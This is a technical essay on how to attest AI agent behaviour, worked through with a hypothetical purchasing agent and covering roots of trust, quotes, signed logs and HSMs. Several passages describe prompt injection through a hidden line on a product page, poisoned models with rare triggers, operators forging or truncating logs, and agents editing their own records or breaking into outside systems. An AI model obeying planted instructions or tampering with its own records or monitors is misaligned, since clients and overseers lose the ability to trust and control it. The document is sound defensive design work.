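# Choosing a root of trust for attesting the behaviour of AI agents

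## What attestation is and what a root of trust does in it

Attestation means producing evidence about a computer system's state or actions that someone elsewhere can check. Typically a machine sends another party signed statements about the software it is running, and that party compares them with what an approved system would send before deciding how to treat the machine. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, give the example of a bank that refuses to transact with any system it cannot confirm is in a good state. For an AI agent, the evidence might concern which model ran, which checks the surrounding software applied, or what the agent did. It is called self-attestation when the agent, or the software and machine running it, produces this evidence about itself. All such arrangements depend on a component, called the root of trust, that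 the checking party has to assume behaves correctly because no lower-level component can provide evidence that it does.

Suppose a client pays an operator to host a purchasing agent, a program built around a language model that compares offers and places orders on the client's behalf. A supplier receives an order from the agent for goods worth 40,000 euros. The operator has told suppliers that the agent runs a particular model version and that its software checks every order against the client's spending limit before sending it. The supplier has never seen the operator's machines. If it ships the goods and the order turns out to have come from altered software, the client may refuse to pay. What evidence should persuade the supplier to accept the order?

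Slides from the Trusted Computing Group (2024), the industry body that writes the specifications for security chips, list two senses that the US standards agency NIST gives the word "attestation". One is a statement that something has met specified requirements. The operator could send an auditor's certificate, which would be attestation in this sense, but the auditor looked at the system on an earlier day, and the supplier wants to know about the machine that sent this order. The other sense comes closer to what the supplier needs, since it involves a signature over measurements held in hardware, which the requester validates for itself.

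### The parts of the agent

Evidence about "the agent" has to be about particular software and data, some of which is much easier to identify precisely than the rest.

| Part | In the purchasing agent | While the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that make up the trained language model | Fixed until the operator loads another version |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, including the client's purchasing rules | Mostly fixed text, though the harness may insert a date or a name |
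| Harness | The ordinary program around the model that builds prompts, calls tools, keeps memory and applies the spending limit | Fixed between updates, apart from settings |
| Tools | Local code for searching catalogues and placing orders, and the outside services it calls | The local code stays fixed; the outside services can change without notice |
| Memory | The current conversation, stored notes, records of earlier purchases | Changes at every step |

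The fixed files suit attestation best because someone can examine them in advance and write down what they should contain. Nobody can approve the future contents of memory in advance, so a machine can only record memory as it changes.

The items in the table are also not all in one place. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protection for agents, draws one attested boundary around the model, local memory, credentials and the checks on tool calls. Retrieval back ends, external storage and outside services are beyond the boundary or only partly within it. The boundary is a conceptual sketch, and the survey does not claim that current systems achieve it. Even in a system that did, an instruction planted in a retrieved document could redirect the agent's tool calls without changing any of the approved fixed files.

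### One exchange, step by step

The exchange uses a hash function, a digital signature and a nonce. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256), and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. The holder of a private key computes a digital signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly that message. A nonce is a fresh random number that the checking party picks for each exchange, so nobody can prepare an answer containing it in advance.

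The names of the parties come from the RATS architecture, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334. The attester, here the operator's machine with the agent on it, produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence and issues a verdict. The relying party, here the supplier, uses that verdict to decide what to do. An endorser, usually a manufacturer, vouches for the attester's equipment, and a reference value provider supplies the measurements the verifier should expect. One organisation can hold several roles, so the supplier might well run its own verifier.

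The supplier holds the order back, obtains a nonce from the verifier and passes it to the operator's machine. This is the challenge.

The machine answers the challenge with measurements. A measurement is a hash of an item of code, configuration or data, which some component takes before the item is used. For the purchasing agent, the items would be the weights, the system prompt, the harness and the local tool code. In many designs, the machine takes these hashes when the agent starts, perhaps weeks before the challenge, and stores them where later software cannot overwrite them.

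The machine then produces a quote, which is a statement of the measurements under a signature from an attestation key, the signing key that the root of trust holds. With M for the measurements, n for the nonce and k for the private attestation key, the quote consists of M and n together with

Sign(k, M ‖ n)

where ‖ means that the machine joins the two before signing. To tie the quote to this particular order, the machine can add the order's hash to the signed material.

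The verifier checks the quote's signature and nonce. These checks show only that whoever holds k signed the values recently, and an operator can generate a key pair on a laptop in a second. The verifier therefore also relies on the endorsement, a signed statement from the manufacturer that the attestation key belongs to genuine equipment. This can be a certificate for a public key whose private half exists only inside the hardware. The verifier stores the manufacturer's public key in advance and can follow the chain of signatures from that key to the quote. Alternatively, it can store the keys of individual machines. Birkholz and colleagues note that this narrows trust to specific devices, which often matters because anyone who physically possesses a device can attack it in ways that outsiders cannot.

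Next the verifier compares M with its reference values, the measurements it expects from an approved version. What a match shows depends on who supplied those values. If the operator supplied the reference value for its own harness and nobody else has inspected that harness, a match shows that the operator is running the program it said it would run, but not what that program does. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) notes that the usual providers of reference values may not be the most trusted source, and that verifiers typically have a policy that names the acceptable sources.

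The verifier signs its verdict and sends it to the supplier, who therefore also relies on the verifier's code for parsing evidence. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, divide a verifier's work into much the same stages and point out that this code handles input an attacker controls. They add that in existing verifiers with a plug-in for each hardware platform, a bug in one plug-in can compromise the verdicts on every platform.

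The supplier still makes the decision. In the RATS architecture, a relying party such as the supplier does not believe by default that an attester is compliant, and it grants access only once an authentic verdict satisfies its own policy. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* warns that attestation has no effect on security if the relying party stores the verdicts and nobody looks at them. A good verdict is also not enough to establish authorisation. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, a genuine machine with an approved harness may be working for another client, so the supplier needs separate evidence that this client authorised this order.

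Here the supplier forwarded the evidence to a verifier. Birkholz and colleagues call this the background-check model. In their passport model, the attester first gets a signed verdict from the verifier, then shows that same verdict to each relying party. An operator whose agent deals with fifty suppliers in an afternoon would probably prefer the passport model, but each supplier then accepts a verdict that may be as old as its expiry date allows.

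The nonce shows that the machine signed the quote after the challenge, but not when it took the measurement. If the machine last hashed the system prompt at nine and the operator replaced the prompt at noon, a quote signed at one o'clock contains a fresh nonce but the old prompt's hash. The Trusted Computing Group's framework describes the same sequence for software updates, and has the update service notify the measuring component, which then measures again. The design cannot rely on that notice when the operator is making the change secretly.

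Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a small version of the exchange for an agent's record of an action, using a software emulation of a TPM (Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores measurements and signs quotes). Sokolov put a digest representing the model into one of the TPM's registers, and bound a SHA-256 hash of the action's outcome, together with a nonce, into the quote. The checker accepted a quote with the expected digest and a fresh nonce. When Sokolov used a different digest to represent a swapped model, the signature was still valid but the registers no longer matched the reference. An old quote sent in reply to a new nonce failed the freshness check, and a forged outcome presented with a genuine quote failed the signature check.

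The results match the design's predictions and show that the messages work together. As Sokolov acknowledges, they show nothing about hardware, because the TPM was an emulator, the digest did not come from a real model file, and the checker skipped the endorsement step. Skipping endorsement matters most because a verifier would use that step to distinguish a real chip from an emulator.

### Where the regress stops

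Suppose the verifier has a valid quote containing the right hash for the harness. Some component on the operator's machine computed that hash, and if the operator had tampered with it, that component could have substituted the hash of any other file. If the component was the operating system, the supplier needs evidence about the operating system, which the bootloader measured before starting it, and about the bootloader, which the start-up firmware measured.

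Birkholz and colleagues describe a stack of this kind, with firmware in read-only memory at the bottom, followed by a bootloader, the kernel, and possibly an application. Each layer hashes the next one before starting it, and also signs the hash or stores it in a tamper-proof way so that the next layer cannot alter the claims about itself. A corrupted kernel could falsify the measurement of the harness, but the record of the kernel's own hash would still reveal the corruption.

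The sequence ends at the read-only firmware, because no earlier layer measured it. The verifier accepts the firmware because the manufacturer has endorsed it. In the RATS architecture, "roots of trust" are usually the components that need endorsements because no evidence about them exists. The Trusted Computing Group's framework states that a root of trust "cannot create meaningful Evidence about itself". A root could sign a statement of its own hash, but this would not show that the root is intact, because a corrupted root could sign the same statement.

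PUFsecurity's *RoT*, a chip vendor's page, reproduces an even blunter definition from the same group, in which others trust the component always to behave as expected because they cannot detect its misbehaviour. A weak component can meet this definition. If the supplier has only a signature from a key stored in a file on the operator's disk, then that key and the software guarding it are the root of trust, and a weak one. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. The supplier has to make that choice about the root without further evidence from the machine.

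The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft out for public comment, treats the root of trust as the "termination point" of the dependencies and says that confidence in it comes from design reviews, audits of manufacturing and physical security. People carry out these activities, and a supplier will normally know about them only through the manufacturer's reputation and published assessments.

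The draft also traces how trust passes upward from the root through a series of keys. In the purchasing agent's case, the vendor signs a statement that the root is securely built into the machine and protects its attestation key. The root uses that key to sign a statement about the measuring software and that software's key. The measuring software then signs a statement about the harness and the key the harness uses for orders. A supplier who receives an order signed with the harness's key can follow the signatures back to the vendor. If any signature is missing, the supplier knows nothing about the program that signed the order.

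### Measuring, storing and reporting

A root of trust has to take the first measurements, protect them from later software, and sign them for outsiders. Different components can do these jobs, although people often speak of the root of trust as one object. TianoCore's *Looking Forward*, from an open-source firmware project, assigns storage and reporting to the TPM and treats the root of trust for measurement as separate. Birkholz and colleagues likewise say that a TPM does not collect claims itself and depends on another component to supply values.

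So if the start-up firmware feeds in a false hash, the chip will store it securely and sign it correctly. An operator who tells the supplier "our servers have TPMs" has accounted for storing and reporting but not measuring, which is where an operator who controls the firmware would interfere in the purchasing case. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that isolates code from the rest of the machine, the processor maker's hardware and firmware, by contrast, generally do all three.

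### The problem of self-report

Many agent systems have no such chain beneath them. The harness writes a record of each action and signs it with a key it holds. For a purchase, the record might include which model ran, that the order passed the spending check, and that the total was 40,000 euros. Nobody without the key can then alter the record undetected. But if the operator replaces the model with a cheaper one and deletes the spending check, while leaving the code that writes the record unchanged, the altered harness still holds the key. It produces the same text as before, with a signature that verifies.

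A signature shows which key signed a record, but not whether the software holding the key produced a true record. According to Sokolov, the difficulty is that every field of such a record comes from the software stack whose integrity is in question. He compares the record to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew, and contrasts it with a flight recorder that a manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The crew may have written the logbook honestly, but an investigator would still want the recorder because the airline neither built it nor controls who reads it.

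A quote signed under a root of trust below the harness can show the supplier that the unaltered harness was running. The supplier can then believe a record that a check "passed" if someone competent has read the harness and found that it writes "passed" only after performing the check. Both conditions are necessary, and the root supplies only the first. The model's own statements about its conduct are weaker evidence. If the model's output includes a sentence claiming that it compared three offers, a signature under the best available root establishes only that the sentence was in the output. The supplier would have to look at the logged tool calls to learn whether the model compared the offers.

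Sokolov acknowledges that hardware attestation doesn't remove the supplier's need for trust, but shifts it to the hardware vendor's endorsements and the verifier's independence. This shift is worthwhile only if the supplier no longer has to trust the party it has reason to doubt. Birkholz and colleagues observe that in many cases the owner of a device must not be able to modify the measuring component or extract its keys. The purchasing agent is one of those cases, because the operator owns the machine and the supplier wants to avoid relying on the operator's word.

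## Stating the claim and the adversary before choosing

A supplier who does not want to rely on the operator's word still has to decide which statement it wants evidence for, and who might falsify that evidence. "The agent is attested" can mean at least seven things. From the easiest to establish to the hardest, with the purchasing agent's version of each, they are:

1. This key signed the record. The key registered to the purchasing agent signed the entry that describes the order.
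2. This machine started this software. The operator's server started the approved firmware, operating system and harness.
3. This model, prompt and tool set were loaded. The harness loaded the model version that the operator advertises, the client's purchasing rules and the approved code for placing orders.
4. This output came from that configuration on this input. The loaded model produced this order after reading these three offers.
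5. A named check ran on every action. The spending check ran on this order and on every other order the agent placed.
6. The actions stayed within a written rule. The agent never spent more than 50,000 euros in a month and bought only from suppliers on the client's list.
7. The agent is disposed to behave well. It will look after the client's interests, including in situations that nobody has tried.

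The claims are ordered by difficulty, but proving a harder claim does not always prove the easier ones. For example, a bank that handles all the agent's payments could confirm the monthly total without knowing which model ran.

### Claims about files and programs

A signature establishes that a key signed a record, and a quote over the start-up hashes establishes that a machine started certain software. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) criticised this kind of attestation as a one-time operation that gives no information about a program's later state or current inputs.

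The claim about the model, prompt and tools extends the hashing to files that the harness loads after it starts. If H is the hash function, the measurements become

M = H(weights) ‖ H(prompt) ‖ H(tool code)

A supplier who checked only the weights would accept an agent whose operator had deleted the client's purchasing rules from the prompt. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that deal with other organisations, requires both the model and the prompt to be checkable because an agent's behaviour depends on both. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) likewise gives the trained model and the configured agent separate identities, so two deployments with the same weights and different prompts count as the same model but different agents.

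Some agents cannot support this claim in full. If the harness calls a model on another company's servers, no component on the operator's machine can hash the weights. The machine can show which address the harness called and which model name it requested, but the company hosting the model would have to attest to the rest. The supplier also learns little from the hash of private code it has never seen, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out.

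To connect an order to the configuration, the machine adds two more hashes to the signed material. If x is everything the model read before it produced the order, and y is the order itself, the machine signs

Sign(k, M ‖ n ‖ H(x) ‖ H(y))

where k is the attestation key and n the nonce. The operator may want to give the supplier only the hash of x, since x contains competitors' offers. In a dispute the operator could disclose x to an arbitrator, who would check it against the hash. The supplier usually cannot confirm the result by running the model again, because the same weights can produce different outputs on the same input. It relies instead on the measured software to compute both hashes honestly, and on other software having no way to obtain the same signature. Haldar and colleagues warn that an attacker could otherwise attest with one program and carry on the conversation with another.

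Proving that a check ran on every order is harder than proving that it ran on one. A signed record from an attested and inspected harness is enough for a single order, but fifty correct records do not rule out a fifty-first order that was never recorded. The designer can close this gap by ensuring that no order can be placed with a supplier unless it passes the check. For instance, the harness might release the key that signs orders only after the check passes, so that an unchecked order would lack a valid signature and suppliers would refuse it.

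*Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) proposes a design in which every tool call must pass through a layer that signs a receipt, and concludes that the agent cannot act undetected. This is true only if the agent has no other way to act. An agent that can open its own network connection could buy from a website that doesn't require a receipt. Even a complete set of receipts doesn't show how well the check works, which is why Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, warn against treating proof that a safety filter ran as proof of safety.

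Checking claims 1 to 5 means checking hashes and signatures, because the claims concern which files a machine held and which program handled an action. To learn what that program does to an order, the supplier still depends on someone who has read the program's code.

### Claims about conduct

A check can run on every order and still fail to keep the agent within the client's rule. Suppose the client allows the agent to spend 50,000 euros a month, but the harness checks only that each order is below 50,000. If the agent places two orders of 40,000 euros in the same month, both pass, and the agent has spent 80,000. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, describe this as a general difficulty with agents, whose individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome that nobody approved.

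So the claim that the actions stayed within a rule is about the whole sequence. For actions a₁, a₂, … and a rule R, it requires

R(a₁, …, aₜ) = allowed, at every step t

A program must be able to compute R from what it can observe. "Spend at most 50,000 euros a month with suppliers on this list" meets this condition because the program needs only amounts, dates and names. "Buy only what the client needs" does not, because the order contains no information about the client's needs. A designer can substitute a list of permitted product codes, but the evidence then shows only that the agent kept to the list. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, write computable rules, such as permitted file paths and network addresses, and monitor agents' system calls against them on clusters that the defender controls.

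The monitor also has to record every action and keep those records. If the operator restores the monitor's stored total from a copy made on the first of the month, the monitor will allow another 50,000 euros. Forough and colleagues note that confidential computing does not prevent this kind of rollback without extra mechanisms to protect stored state. The operator could also run two copies of the agent, each with its own total. According to Otsuka and colleagues, a single agent identity can run as hundreds of simultaneous instances, all presenting the same credential. Enforcing the client's rule requires one total for all the copies, probably best kept where the operator cannot duplicate it, such as at the client's bank.

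### Why no root reaches disposition

A disposition concerns what the agent would do across all the inputs it might receive. The weights and prompt together define a function from inputs to possible outputs. Attestation can identify that function exactly without showing how it behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. For example, a purchasing agent with unchanged hashes might compare offers carefully when a catalogue is short but pick the first result when it is long. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that an assessment made at enrolment is inherently incomplete, because the same weights can behave differently depending on context and interaction history.

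Prompt injection makes the difficulty worse. An attacker places text in material the agent will read, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. Suppose a rival supplier's product page contains a line, invisible to human visitors, stating that the client has already approved the product and that no comparison is necessary. The agent reads the page and places the order. Nobody has altered the weights, the system prompt or the harness, so a quote made after the order contains the same measurements as one made before it. Otsuka and colleagues describe such an agent, which passes every cryptographic check while it carries out an attacker's instructions.

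The machine could also hash the product page as part of x. That would help an investigator, who could recover the page and find the planted line. But the hash would not show whether the model had obeyed the line. To find that out, the investigator would have to look at the order and judge whether it was sensible.

A better reply is to attest test results. An evaluator could run the model on ten thousand purchasing tasks, some containing planted instructions, and sign the scores together with the hash of the weights. The supplier would then have evidence of how those weights behaved on those tasks. How well it predicts behaviour on the next order depends on how closely the tasks resemble real purchases, which a stronger root of trust does not change. Tests can also miss deliberate sabotage. Forough and colleagues point out that a model whose weights someone poisoned during training will attest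 correctly and run faithfully. If the poisoned behaviour appears only after a rare phrase, tests without that phrase will not reveal it.

Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether cryptography could ever prove an agent's intent. If someone proved that a particular network never produces a certain kind of output, the network's hash could link that proof to the running agent. The supplier would then rely on the proof for the agent's behaviour and on the root of trust only to establish which network is running.

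### Earlier attempts to attest properties

Even before language models, identifying a program did not establish what it would do, and in 2004 two research teams proposed ways around this problem. Haldar and colleagues argued that a verifier wants to know whether a program obeys a policy, whereas ordinary attestation shows only which binary is running. Lists of approved binaries also become unmanageable, since a program with twenty patches that users can apply in any combination has more than a million possible versions.

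Semantic remote attestation does the checking on the machine being attested. A trusted virtual machine (a program that runs portable code such as Java's, not an emulated computer) runs the application and checks the properties that the party requesting attestation asks for. In the prototype, that party sent a small "protocol watcher" to a modified Java virtual machine, where it inspected outgoing messages in a simplified file-sharing network. The watcher checked that a machine announced only its own address and offered only files it had. A run of 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the watcher, so monitoring simple rules added almost no time. The prototype had no trusted hardware, and its chain of certificates began at the operating system, so the experiment doesn't show whether a hostile owner could defeat the scheme.

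The verifier in this scheme must trust the virtual machine, its standard libraries and all the software beneath them, which it still identifies by their hashes, but it can accept any application that satisfies the requested properties. The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be a measured harness that runs a rule written by the client. Haldar and colleagues also proposed analysing an application's code before running it. This is possible because Java's portable code keeps its types and class structure, whereas a model's weights contain nothing comparable to analyse.

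Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, were more worried about what the verifier learns. A verifier that sees a machine's exact configuration can refuse everything except a few mainstream products, shutting out Linux users, for example. An observer of the exchange also learns which software to attack. Sadeghi and Stüble therefore bring in a third party that both sides trust. It evaluates a configuration S₀ and signs a certificate that S₀ provides a property P:

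cert(sk; S₀, P)

where sk is the third party's signing key. In one version, an extended TPM checks the certificate, confirms that the machine's own measured configuration is S₀, and signs P together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier learns that the machine has the property but not which software provides it. An operator with a secret system prompt could use this method to show that an auditor had approved the prompt without disclosing it.

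The verifier must trust both the TPM and the third party's judgement, and judging is the difficult part. Sadeghi and Stüble do not cover how to evaluate properties, and they concede that deriving them automatically from a configuration is difficult, if not impossible, in practice. Certificates also go out of date. If someone finds a bug in S₀ the day after certification, the third party must revoke the certificate and verifiers must hear about it. The paper calls short validity periods a "simple but unsatisfying" remedy.

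Similar certificates have appeared for agents. In *AgentDID* (2026), an issuer checks an agent's compliance claims and signs credentials for it. One example credential records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of test tasks. The credential attaches the score to the agent's identifier, so a supplier would also need evidence that the identifier still belongs to the configuration that was tested. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a variant in which a language model inside a TEE inspects and scores an operator's private code without the code leaving the TEE. This keeps the code secret, but the supplier then depends on the auditing model, which may miss a flaw that a human auditor would have caught.

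### Whom the evidence has to withstand

Evidence that protects against one adversary may be useless against another. A key stored in a file on the operator's disk can stop a stranger from forging the agent's records, but it can't stop the operator from doing so.

| Adversary | What it controls | In the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Text and data that the agent reads, including web pages, messages and replies from tools | A rival supplier plants instructions on a product page |
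| Operator | The harness, prompt, settings and model files, administrator access, and the choice of which records to send | The operator installs a cheaper model and deletes the spending check |
| Cloud host | The hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), plus the scheduling, storage and network of a rented server | The host copies the key for signing orders from unprotected memory |
| Someone with physical access | The circuit board, the memory modules and the connections between chips | A technician attaches a probe between processor and memory |
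| Equipment maker | The design of the root, its firmware updates and the keys behind its endorsements | The maker endorses a key that exists outside any genuine chip |
| The agent itself | Its own outputs, and whatever its tools and permissions allow | The agent uses a code-running tool to edit its spending records |

Forough and colleagues describe four classes of adversary: an external attacker, a compromised tenant on the same server, a malicious infrastructure operator and a compromised agent. They regard the infrastructure operator, roughly the cloud host in the table, as the main adversary that confidential computing is meant to defeat. They have no separate class for the company that deploys the agent, which is the party the supplier suspects. A TEE that keeps the cloud host out of the agent's memory does not stop the deploying company from putting bad software there. The evidence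 is reliable against that company only if the measurements cover everything the company can change, including any remote login it left in the system.

Who has physical access depends on where the server is. The operator of the purchasing agent owns the machine the agent runs on and can open the case, so the supplier has to consider probes as well as altered software. If the operator moved the agent to a rented server, the cloud host's staff would have that access instead. Forough and colleagues treat invasive physical attacks as a risk that remains even with confidential computing.

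A dishonest equipment maker would be even harder to detect, because the chain of signatures the verifier checks ends with the maker's own. An office furniture supplier can reasonably accept this risk, but a defence ministry buying foreign chips might not.

The agent can be an adversary even when the operator is honest. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that in July OpenAI agents under test had broken into the real systems of another company, Hugging Face. To defend against the agent, the design has to keep the signing key and the monitor out of reach of the agent's tools.

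One adversary can also acquire another's powers. An outsider who plants text that the agent obeys can do whatever the agent's tools permit, and an agent that obtains the administrator's password can do nearly everything the operator can do remotely. A designer who lists only the outsider as an adversary may therefore need evidence that would withstand an attack by the operator.

### The designer's form

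The designer can now fill in the claim, the adversary, the relying party and how long the evidence must last. The supplier and the client both rely on evidence about the purchasing agent, but their answers differ.

| Field | Supplier | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The approved harness, with the stated model and prompt, ran the spending check on this order, and the order passed | All orders this month, taken together, stayed within 50,000 euros and the list of approved suppliers |
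| Adversary | The operator, with administrator rights and physical access to its own server | The operator, outsiders who plant instructions, and the agent itself |
| Relying party | The supplier, which decides whether to ship | The client, which decides whether to pay and whether to keep using the agent |
| How long the evidence must last | Two days until shipment, then three years in case of a dispute | Until the monthly accounts close, then three years in case of a dispute |

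The supplier needs a narrower claim than "a named check ran on every action". It is shipping one order and does not need to know whether the operator skipped the check on other orders, so it does not need proof that the records are complete. The client needs that proof, because an unrecorded order would make the monthly total wrong. Neither claim requires evidence that the agent has good intentions. A client who wants reassurance about that should ask for test results and decide how far to believe them.

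In the adversary field, the designer should also estimate what a successful attack would be worth. One order, worth 40,000 euros, might not justify laboratory work on a chip. But if fifty suppliers rely on the same attestation key to accept orders of that size, an operator who extracts the key can deceive all of them, which puts 2 million euros at stake.

The last field matters because a nonce helps only at the moment of decision. Three years later, the supplier can defend its decision to ship only if it has kept the quote, the endorsement certificates, the reference values and a record of which keys the manufacturer had revoked when the decision was made, and can show when it received them. Someone who extracts the attestation key in the second year can sign a backdated quote, and the signature will verify. The supplier can protect itself by sending a hash of the evidence to an independent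 timestamping service on the day of the order.

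## Software keys, logs and outside monitors

An operator with no special hardware can still offer the supplier several kinds of evidence. The easiest to provide is the model's output when someone asks which model it is.

### A model's statements about its own identity

*Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to extract hidden system prompts, reports that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) misidentified their developer at some point, five of them as OpenAI. A likely cause is training text that contains self-descriptions from the leading developers' models.

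The error rate depends heavily on how someone asks. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity inside stories, puzzles and pictures, and held 90 or 120 conversations with each of 16 models. The share of conversations in which a model directly gave a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. It fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6. They expect models to do adequately when the question is direct, as a supplier's would be. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) supports this for four reasoning models, which named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials. However, none of them gave its exact model name, and an operator who wants to save money may well swap in a cheaper model from the same family.

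More accurate answers wouldn't solve the supplier's problem, because the operator can write "you are model X" in the system prompt or have the harness replace the answer before sending it. Statistical tests that an outsider runs on a model's answers are harder to fool. *Forty Questions* (2026) used one-word questions to match 92 of 96 online endpoints to the claimed model.

### Signed action records

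Most proposals for agent evidence have the harness write an entry for each action and sign it. Many of these proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) lists seven competing ones.

An entry for the purchasing agent's order might hold the time, the agent's version, the client's account, the tool it called, the tool's arguments (supplier, goods and amount), the result, and a reference number that also appears in the supplier's records. The arguments are easy to leave out, but an entry that records only "placed order" can't be used to check a spending limit. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the minimum audit fields in one current IETF draft include the requested action but not details such as its recipient.

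*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format with separate entries for messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. It requires a model identifier even when the model is unknown. The harness writes this identifier, so it may not match the model that ran.

That format puts one signature over the whole record. Others, including Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, also link the entries in a hash chain, where each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

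hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

The chain starts from an agreed value h₀, and the harness signs the latest hash. Suppose the agent's log has four entries, and someone later changes the amount in the second entry from 40,000 to 14,000 euros. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| i | Original entry | Stored hᵢ | Entry after the change | Recomputed hᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetched three offers | 7c1e | Same | 7c1e |
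| 2 | Spending check passed, 40,000 euros | b492 | Spending check passed, 14,000 euros | 05da |
| 3 | Placed order 118 | e83f | Same | 91c6 |
| 4 | Received confirmation | 2ad7 | Same | f30b |

The text of entries 3 and 4 hasn't changed, but their hashes have, because each hash depends on the one before it. The harness signed 2ad7, but a checker who recomputes the chain gets f30b, so the signature fails. Deleting the second entry would break the chain in the same way, but cutting entries off the end would not. If the harness also signed e83f when that was the latest hash, a log that stops at entry 3 still verifies, and only someone who has seen 2ad7 would notice that entry 4 was missing.

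To hide the change, the editor has to recompute the last three hashes and sign f30b. An outsider can't do this without the key, but the operator has it and can rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds. The chain therefore helps against the operator only if somebody else already holds one of the old hashes.

A hash-chained log can contain false entries even if nobody has altered it since it was written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness write false entries while it ran. The harness left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and recorded a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28. They also looked at sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

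Records can be incomplete even when no one is dishonest. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model again, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that the logs of 19 of 28 unmodified runs were missing replies for this reason or a similar one. The logs looked orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the harness.

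### Public append-only logs

The operator can give outsiders the old hashes by publishing them. A public append-only log accepts entries, or hashes of entries, and never deletes any. It usually combines them in a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root hash. Anyone who holds the root can use a short list of hashes, about 20 for a log of a million entries, to check that a particular entry is in the log. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

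If the operator later changes the 40,000 euros to 14,000, the altered entry no longer matches the published root. Publishing the root also makes it harder to show different histories to different people. Suppose the operator shows the supplier a log that includes order 118 and the client one that doesn't. The two logs have different roots, so the client and the supplier will discover the deception if they compare roots or take them from a place where everyone sees the same value. The log's host could attempt the same deception, so the comparison should not depend on the host.

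How often the operator publishes also matters. The vendor draft *AFiR* (Rotzin, 2026) puts one root hash for each agent session on a public blockchain. Until the hash is published, the operator can rewrite the session, so an operator that publishes once a day has up to a day to alter the record.

According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a published hash can prove that a record existed and has not changed, but not that it was truthful or that anyone had authorised the action. The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a hash chain with a blockchain and lists completeness as a non-goal. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) uses a public log to stop anyone later denying that a record existed, and attestation to provide evidence about where the record came from.

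Zhao proves that signing a log cannot guarantee that it is complete. In one possible history of a month, the agent places orders a and b, both with the client's approval. In another, it also places order c without approval, and the harness leaves c out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, including its hashes and signatures. A checker that reads only that log must give the same verdict on both histories, so it cannot safely certify that the client approved every order.

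The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, which is generous to the operator. Disproving a claim is easier than supporting it. If an order certainly happened and a complete list of approvals doesn't include it, the claim that every order was approved is false.

Zhao illustrates the problem with an invented case about emails. The agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments. The company's mail gateway, which another team runs, lists four. The gateway's record shows that the log may be incomplete, but it can't show who sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account.

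### Moving the key into a hardware security module

So far, the signing key could have been a file on the operator's disk. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that generates and stores keys and signs data for authorized callers. Programs send it a hash and get back a signature, without ever receiving the private key.

An intruder who has access to a server for an hour and copies a key file can forge records from anywhere for years. If the key is in a hardware security module (HSM), the intruder can obtain signatures only while they can reach the module. The operator can cut off that access and, if the module counts its signatures, find out how many it made in that hour.

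The module hardly changes what the operator can do, because the operator decides which programs may call it. The operator can send it f30b from the altered chain and receive a valid signature. The module receives only that short string, which doesn't show whether the order was for 40,000 or 14,000 euros or whether anyone ran the spending check. The operator can also have the module sign a new record with last month's date, unless the time comes from a source the operator doesn't control.

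The *AFiR* draft includes a signed document that gives the hash of the model's weights, and its table of threats lists this document as covering model substitution. Rotzin acknowledges in the text that trust rests on the operator's key management, not hardware isolation. An operator that has swapped the model can therefore go on signing the old hash, which a reader who checks only the table could easily miss.

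An HSM can provide more protection if someone other than the operator controls it. For example, the client could keep the HSM that signs orders and let it sign only after the client's own software has updated the monthly total. The operator then cannot skip the check when ordering from a supplier that requires the signature. This protection comes from the client's control over the check, while the HSM only prevents the operator from taking the key.

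### A second record outside the harness

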